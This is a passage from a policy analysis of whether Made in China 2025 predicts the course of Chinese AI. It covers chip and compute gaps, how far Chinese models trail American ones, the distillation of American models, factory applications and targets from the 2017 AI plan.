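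More broadly, Blaugher and colleagues think the plan's most lasting legacy may be its overlapping clusters of manufacturers, suppliers and research centres, which help one another to innovate. The 2025 annual report calls these "interlocking innovation flywheels", and Luong used the phrase in March 2026 to argue that China's factories will help to improve its AI. The Commission's explicit link is therefore mostly causal: Made in China 2025 built up an industrial base that is now useful for AI. The claim that China's AI plan copies Made in China 2025, and should be expected to have similar results, is a different one, which readers largely infer from the documents being placed side by side.

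The causal claim and the analogy need different evidence. The causal claim depends on whether data from Chinese factories makes Chinese models better, while the analogy depends on whether the AI industry responds to subsidies and protection as the battery or shipbuilding industries did.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's latest annual report, *2026 Annual Report to Congress*, published on 18 November 2026, covers AI in more depth than Made in China 2025. Its eighth chapter, "Silicon to Sovereignty", examines China's bid to control the AI stack "from Wafer to Weights". None of the ten chapter titles mentions that plan.

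According to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), the Commission wants exporters of advanced AI chips to certify that sales to China will not use up manufacturing capacity that the United States needs. For Chinese open-weight models, it proposes independent security assessments and time-limited permits in designated uses such as critical infrastructure, and more disclosure of where models come from.

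Chinese media dispute the Commission's good faith. Global Times' *USCC's Arrogant Report Lacks Ability to Understand China and the World* (2025) carried the charge that the 2025 annual report was "a highly politicized document based on pre-set conclusions". 观察者网's *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷：中国占尽优势，咱也得搞* (2026), from a nationalist news site, calls the Commission hawkish and mocks its vice chair, Mike Kuiken, for complaining of a cold reception when he led its first delegation to China in seven years. It also quotes a more measured observer, the technology analyst Denis Simon, as saying that Beijing regards the Commission as a participant in policy rather than a neutral fact-finder. That seems fair, since the Commission's job includes recommending laws. It is a reason to check how the Commission selected its evidence, but it doesn't make the evidence wrong, and the staff scorecard did record many Chinese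 failures.

### Four uses of one precedent

People who cite Made in China 2025 in discussions of AI often make quite different points. Some treat it as a template that Beijing is using again. Blaugher and colleagues come close to this view when they describe a "familiar playbook" in older types of chips, in which China builds more capacity than the world needs and then undercuts competitors abroad. Luong applies the general idea to AI.

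Those who see a precedent for China's AI plan do not all choose Made in China 2025. In a joint report on Chinese AI models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) calls open-weight release a deliberate state strategy to make other countries dependent. It compares this strategy to the spread of Huawei and ZTE's cheap telecoms equipment through small American networks, which Congress later paid billions of dollars to remove. This may be the closer parallel for models that American companies already use, because those models raise concerns about customers' security more than competitors' market share.

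The US Chamber of Commerce sees the precedent as a warning to China's rivals. In its foreword to Rhodium's 2026 report, it argues that the world underestimated Made in China 2025. The Chamber's members compete with Chinese companies and gain from such warnings, but the record gives the argument some support. A government that looked only at the missed chip targets would have been badly prepared for Chinese competition in older chips.

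Others see the 2015 plan as a warning about waste. Their main evidence from it is Branstetter and Li's finding of little or no gain in productivity, and the half-empty data centres suggest that AI spending has the same weakness. This argument is compatible with the Chamber's, because a policy can be wasteful and still do great damage to foreign competitors, as with electric cars.

Beijing can also take the precedent as a warning that published targets provoke countermeasures, as the Green Book's market-share targets did before the 2018 tariffs. Chinese officials seem to have drawn this lesson when they stopped using the plan's name. AI Plus sets targets for adoption at home, which also makes it much harder to read as a plan to take over foreign markets. If officials meant to be discreet, they have had limited success. Congressional committees are now demanding action against Chinese AI models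 because of what the models can do and how many Americans use them, even though there is no published target for their share of the world market.

### The case against the analogy

Specialists disagreed about the 2017 AI plan from the start. DigiChina's four translators published three readings of it. In one, the plan was a legacy of central planning and "not a moonshot". In another, it was a bureaucratic manoeuvre by the ministries that wrote it, though it showed unusual foresight about governing AI. In the third, it was a detailed plan that might lead to China "surpassing the United States". Because the translators disagreed about whether the plan was a strategy or a bid for influence, its resemblance to Made in China 2025 is weak evidence of what would follow.

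Jeffrey Ding, then a researcher at Oxford, testified at the Commission's 2019 hearing that China was not poised to overtake the United States in AI, because the United States had structural advantages in research quality and in the basic layers of the technology, such as chips. His point was about capability more than policy design, but it bears on the analogy because the sectors where Made in China 2025 did worst also tended to have strong foreign incumbents and closely held knowledge.

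David Lin (2026) makes the most direct challenge in *Forged in a Knife Fight*, arguing that Washington has mistaken a chaotic market for a state plan and that market forces drive Chinese AI as much as state direction does. Among China's roughly 5,100 AI firms, he finds three forms of involution, the same destructive competition that has ruined profits in electric cars.

Chinese AI companies compete on price. In May 2024 ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model by 99 percent, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days. Two years later DeepSeek permanently cut the price of its V4-Pro model by 75 percent. AI companies also poach one another's researchers, sometimes with offers worth millions, and Lin thinks they train fewer new ones as a result. More than thirty provincial governments back their preferred companies, and some invest in firms from other provinces. Anhui's AI plan cites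 regional competition, not national strategy, as the reason for its investments.

Lin's evidence is good, but it would count against the analogy only if Made in China 2025 had been centrally directed, which it was not. Blaugher and colleagues say it mobilised private enterprise as well as state resources. BYD, its greatest success, is a private company, and local governments backed rival firms much as they now do in AI. In Guangzhou, officials forced out existing businesses to make room for solar companies and their suppliers. Lin himself notes that involution is not unique to AI. His account refutes the idea that Beijing runs the AI industry like an army, but it also makes the industry look more like the sectors in the 2015 plan.

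Lin also accepts that Beijing's policies partly shape all three kinds of competition. Provinces are presumably eager to produce the next DeepSeek in part because the central government made AI a national priority. The same was true of electric cars, where Beijing chose the industry and left local governments and companies to compete in it.

Even so, electric car makers relied on state support from the start, whereas the AI price war began with ByteDance, a large private company that could fund it from its other businesses. Chinese internet firms had also entered AI before the state had a plan for it. Subsidies may matter less to such companies than they did to a battery maker in 2015. If so, the results of Made in China 2025 are a better guide to the parts of AI that depend on state money, such as chips and data centres, than to the models.

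## What does the comparison predict about Chinese AI, and is it happening?

If the record of Made in China 2025 is a guide, China's results in AI should be as uneven as its results in manufacturing. The four explanations for that unevenness were barriers to entry, access to foreign technology, the strength of foreign incumbents, and China's talent for improving manufacturing rather than for basic research. They lead to different forecasts for AI chips, models and applications. By December 2026 there was enough evidence to check the forecasts for chips and models fairly well, but there was much less evidence on applications.

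### Chips and compute

All four explanations predict slow progress in chips. A few foreign companies dominate the design and production of AI chips, they took decades to build up their know-how, and the United States restricts what they can sell to China. Large subsidies should therefore buy many factories and data centres but relatively few competitive chips.

The best measurement of a Chinese AI site comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) counted the cooling units visible in satellite images, worked out how much power the buildings could use, and estimated from Huawei's sales which chips were inside. They concluded in November 2026 that the site, in Inner Mongolia, had as much compute as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which first shipped in 2022. That is about 7 percent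 of the compute at SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, though the uncertainty in the chip estimate allows anything from 3 to 12 percent. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

A comparison of two sites doesn't measure two countries, but chip production supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the largest of China's chip designers, to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against Nvidia's 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also far more powerful, so Huawei's output would provide less than 4 percent as much computing power. The immediate bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that feed data to the processor. Huawei has relied on stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory, and with only Chinese-made memory its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Its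 leading chip of 2025 also contained processor dies made in Taiwan.

China is much closer to the United States in buildings and power. Counting data centres of all kinds, *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts China's capacity at over 24 gigawatts in September 2026, compared with a projected 56 gigawatts for the United States at the end of the year. The pattern is the same as in shipyards and jet engines, where the state could pay for facilities but could not supply experience. A shortage of money may still be part of the problem. Luong cites estimates that China's main cloud providers invested less than $40 billion in 2025, while four American companies invested at least $350 billion, although another estimate for China was $98 billion. Chinese companies presumably invest less partly because they cannot buy the chips they want.

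Chinese chips improved their position during 2026. They were already common for inference, the everyday running of a finished model, which is easier than training. Training starts with pre-training, in which a model learns basic patterns from huge amounts of data, and continues with post-training, which refines its behaviour and needs less compute. In June 2026, Shen knew of no top Chinese model pre-trained on domestic chips (*Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*, 2026). That month, a Huawei-led team reported post-training DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model on 1,000 of Huawei's Ascend AI chips (James, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, 2026).

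Several companies have since gone further. Chi and Xu (2026), in *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*, an article in the state-run Global Times, report that the delivery company Meituan trained its LongCat-2.0 model entirely on 50,000 domestic chips. In early December China Telecom released Xing4.1-Preview, trained entirely on 8,192 Ascend chips. That cluster equals roughly 6,200 H100s by Epoch AI's conversion. China can therefore now train a large model on its own hardware, but at a small fraction of the scale available to American labs. On 1 December DeepSeek published its software for running models on Ascend chips and said that the chips had met the highest standards of inference in its own service, according to Chu (2026), in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*.

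Chinese AI developers say they are short of compute. On 6 December, MiniMax founder Yan Junjie gave his company's new M4 model 50 out of 100 and blamed limited computing power. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects to go a year or more between major releases, instead of six months, if it loses all its overseas compute, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Companies have a motive to blame hardware for a disappointing model, but Yan spoke at MiniMax's own launch event, in front of a Huawei engineer, where praising Chinese chips would have been more convenient.

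The forecast for chips looks right, but American export controls make it hard to tell how much of the result is due to Chinese policy. The controls slow Chinese chipmakers by keeping advanced chipmaking machines out of the country. They also give Chinese labs a reason to use domestic chips they might otherwise avoid, which creates a protected market like the one the battery rule created for electric cars.

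Overseas data centres also complicate the verdict, because they let Chinese labs use Nvidia chips without importing them. ServerNews's *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reported in October that this access was equivalent to one million H100s for the year, more than Huawei's entire output that year, and was expected to reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Washington has since moved to close this route. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that since 19 November advanced chips have needed a US licence if they are for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

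Direct sales could have the opposite effect. The Council on Foreign Relations, which favours keeping the controls, estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would provide more compute than China could produce itself until at least 2028. US export decisions can therefore change China's supply of compute more than several years of Chinese industrial policy can.

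### Models

The comparison predicts faster progress in models. Researchers publish many of their methods, a new company can rent chips instead of building a factory, and the leading American companies are strong but young. If China is better at improving technology than inventing it, its labs should follow closely but rarely lead.

That is roughly what has happened. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index, and every model at the frontier of that index since 2023 has been American. In data running to at least December 2025, Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. The gap then seems to have narrowed. From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models, many of which are Chinese, were an average of four months behind the best closed ones. Bloomberg Intelligence measured the gap in performance rather than time. That gap fell to a record low of 6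 percent in June, from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026).

The size of the gap between Chinese and American models depends on the test. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and published results on 35 benchmarks. By scaling01's count, K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 (*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, 2026). A week later, American and British government testers published an evaluation of K3's hacking ability. K3 scored 32.2 percent, compared with an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). Developers can choose which benchmarks to publish, so the government result is probably the better guide, at least for hacking.

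Another Chinese lab soon did better at hacking. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that in September 2026 an American developer judged the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, comparable to Mythos Preview at building complete cyberattacks. Mythos Preview is an American model that was deemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committee concludes that one can no longer assume Chinese models are safely six months behind in cybersecurity. Matching a five-month-old model still means a lag of about five months, but anyone can now download the capability.

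By late November the trend may have turned again. *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (The News International, 2026) reported that American restrictions were delaying releases such as Z.ai's GLM-5.5, and *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned of a gap of up to nine months. A fair estimate of the gap at the end of 2026 is therefore four to nine months. This estimate covers only released models, and cases like Mythos Preview show that American labs may have stronger unreleased ones.

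China's fast following in AI fits the forecast, but it is only weak evidence for the four explanations. Someone who had given more weight to the cost of training and the strength of OpenAI and Google could have used the same explanations to predict a much wider gap.

### Distillation as technology transfer

The nearest equivalent in AI to the technology transfer behind China's high-speed trains is distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This passes on some of the stronger model's abilities without revealing its parameters or how its makers trained it.

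American officials say Chinese labs have done this on a large scale. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). The House committee says federal investigators found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs. It concludes that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted this way, and that American firms are helping to supply the training data.

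*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) reports that distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique in talks in July. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

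The second view seems more plausible, since distillation cannot explain everything Chinese labs have achieved. Luong credits DeepSeek with popularising large "mixture-of-experts" models among open developers. These models save compute by activating only their most relevant parts for each task. Chinese labs also distil their own models and build on one another's. DeepSeek, for example, transferred the reasoning ability of its R1 model to a smaller one from Alibaba's Qwen family. Still, outsiders cannot see how much of a model's training data came from American systems, so nobody has a reliable figure for how much of the progress is due to distillation.

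Distillation differs from a joint venture as a form of technology transfer in two ways that matter for the forecast. The foreign train makers agreed to the exchange, but American labs get nothing comparable in return and are trying to stop distillation. Distillation also has to be repeated with every new generation of models, whereas a train maker that has learned a design can keep using and improving it for many years. If American labs can block access to their new models, China loses a source of progress.

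If the gap widens sharply in 2027, after the recent crackdown, distillation was probably important. The result will be hard to interpret, though, because the rule on overseas data centres took effect at almost the same time. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* says the two restrictions together threaten methods that Chinese developers have long relied on.

### Applications and robots

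Given its record of improving manufacturing, China should do best at using AI in factories. Luong's *Two Loops* proposes a specific mechanism by which this would happen.

The first loop is digital. A Chinese lab releases an open-weight model, other developers adapt it to their own needs and publish the results, and their improvements help the next round of models. The second loop is in the physical economy. A factory trains one of these models further on its own production data, for example to spot defects. Using the model produces more data, which improves the model and allows the factory to use it for harder tasks. Small, specialised models connect the two loops, because they are cheap to adapt and don't need the most advanced chips. If these loops work, export controls aimed at frontier training will do little to stop them.

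There is good evidence that people use and adapt Chinese models. In August 2025, these models overtook American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open models. By the end of that year, developers had made over 100,000 derivatives of Qwen models. But downloads only measure how widely models spread. They don't show that wide use produces better systems, which is the important step in the argument.

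Luong offers one measured factory result for that step. At a plant in Guangdong, data from high-definition cameras helped AI improve quality inspection, which cut equipment repair rates by 20 percent and saved over 1 million yuan ($140,000) a year. This is useful, but the saving is small and Luong doesn't compare the plant with similar factories elsewhere. The result also doesn't show that the plant's data improved a model used anywhere else, which a national advantage would require.

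Luong acknowledges several obstacles to such sharing. Chinese law limits the exchange of personal data. In April 2025 Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, described China's high-quality data as "fragmented and scattered". Factories that compete fiercely on price also have little reason to give rivals their production data. The government is trying to help with public data platforms and accounting rules that let companies count data as an asset. These measures create a market for data, but they don't prove that the data improves models.

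Robots are the more ambitious test. Chinese companies such as AgiBot and Fourier have published training data for robots, and a team at Shanghai AI Lab built a robot-control system on a small Qwen model. However, robots everywhere still struggle outside controlled settings. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), they succeed in 89.4 percent of tasks in one software simulation but in only 12 percent of real household tasks. Data from real use would probably help close this gap, which makes Luong's idea reasonable. So far, adoption figures support the prediction that China will be strong in applications, but the performance of the resulting systems provides very little support.

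### Results against the 2017 plan

China has almost certainly met the main industry target that its 2017 AI plan set for 2025, which was a core AI industry worth more than 400 billion yuan. Chi and Xu put the industry at over 1.2 trillion yuan, with more than 6,600 companies, in December 2026, so it could have missed the target only if it had tripled within a year. It has apparently also passed the 2030 target of 1 trillion yuan. These are official industry figures, and whether China met the targets depends on which companies officials count as "core".

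The plan's general goal for 2025 was to lead the world in some technologies and applications. Given the download figures for that year, China can make a good case that it leads in open-weight models, but not in high-end chips, which the State Council named as a weakness in 2017. As with Made in China 2025, China did well on the size of the industry and less well on the hardest technology. The big overshoot is probably due more to the worldwide AI boom since 2022, which the drafters could not have foreseen, than to the plan.

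### A frontier that keeps moving

Made in China 2025 did best where the technology was mature or the foreign incumbents were weak. In a mature industry, a slow follower can still catch up because the product it is copying doesn't change much in the meantime. AI is changing faster. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the record for the largest AI data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024, a rate of more than threefold a year.

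If a follower starts with 10 percent of the leader's compute and doubles it every year while the leader triples its own, the follower will have about 7 percent of the leader's compute after one year, and its share will keep falling.

| | Leader | Follower | Follower's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 10 | 10 percent |
| After one year | 300 | 20 | 6.7 percent |
| After two years | 900 | 40 | 4.4 percent |

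The follower has quadrupled its compute in two years, which would look like a success in a government report, but it is further behind than when it started. A localisation target would not measure this gap, because a country can supply all of its own chips and still have far fewer than its rival.

The doubling in this example is close to Huawei's growth, from 800,000 AI chips in 2025 to an expected 1.5 million in 2026. But China's total AI computing power may be growing faster. Chi and Xu report that it rose by 146 percent in the year to September 2026, to about two and a half times its earlier level. At that rate the follower's share would fall to 6.7 percent after two years instead of 4.4 percent. China would also gain ground if American data centres grew more slowly for lack of electricity or investors.

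Model quality need not fall as much as a country's share of compute. In the example, the follower starts with as much compute as the leader had about two years earlier, yet Chinese models are only months behind. Efficiency explains part of the difference. Yan said that MiniMax had increased M4's efficiency 55-fold in two months, partly by having it use only about 0.2 percent of the data in its calculations. Published research probably explains much of the rest, along with overseas data centres and distillation, both of which the United States is now restricting. Efficiency is also an unreliable way to catch up, because American labs can adopt any method that Chinese labs publish and run it on more chips.

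Others doubt that the frontier is the right thing to measure. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as pursuing other kinds of progress because of Beijing's priorities and constraints on the industry. Luong argues that leadership may go to the country whose models are cheapest and most widely used. In January 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had the same score on one composite index, but K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) and GPT-5.2 cost $4.81. Airbnb already uses Qwen for customer service, where a slightly better model would make little difference.

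Low prices may not last, however. The House committee reports that leading Chinese developers are losing a lot of money and depend on state funds and subsidised compute. It also reports that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. As with electric cars, though, losses at Chinese companies would not protect their foreign competitors.

Continued progress at the frontier therefore matters more for some uses than for others. Once a cheap Chinese model is good enough for a hotel chatbot or an inspection camera, further American progress is of little value to the buyer. In cybersecurity, no fixed level of ability is enough, because a defender has to match the best attacker and can lose by being five months behind.
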